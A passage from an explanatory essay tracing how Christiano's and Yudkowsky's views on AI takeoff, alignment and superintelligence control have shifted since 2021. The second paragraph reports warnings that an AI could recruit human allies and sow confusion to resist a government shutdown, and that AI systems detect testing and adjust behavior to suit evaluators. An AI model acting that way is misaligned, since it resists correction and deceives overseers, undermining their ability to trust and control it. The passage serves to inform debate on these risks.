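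He has changed his mind less about how AI will improve. In the interview he talks about an intelligence explosion, but his 2021 argument already ended in one, after a year or two of visible acceleration. He still hopes that AI will help solve alignment, though he now expects much of that help to come during the explosion. He does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He thinks AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because otherwise China could steal the technology partway through, and the companies would then have to keep going even if their models were going wrong.

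The lectures also show why he no longer counts on a visible danger to produce a clear response. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports his warning that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies. He added that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to suit the evaluator. In 2021 he had valued even six months of warning, but an AI that acted this way could make that warning much harder to use.

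### Yudkowsky since 2021

Yudkowsky's view of takeoff has changed much less. In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The book mainly argues that nobody knows how to give such an AI the goals its developers want. Yudkowsky had already told Christiano in 2021 that this would be a problem at any takeoff speed.

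Yudkowsky's complaint in November 2026 about OpenAI's text-prediction graph was almost the same as one he had made to Christiano five years earlier. The two men now give much more similar warnings about the next few years, but mainly because Christiano has moved his predicted dates earlier. Yudkowsky has not adopted Christiano's view that measured trends are the best guide to what AI will do next.
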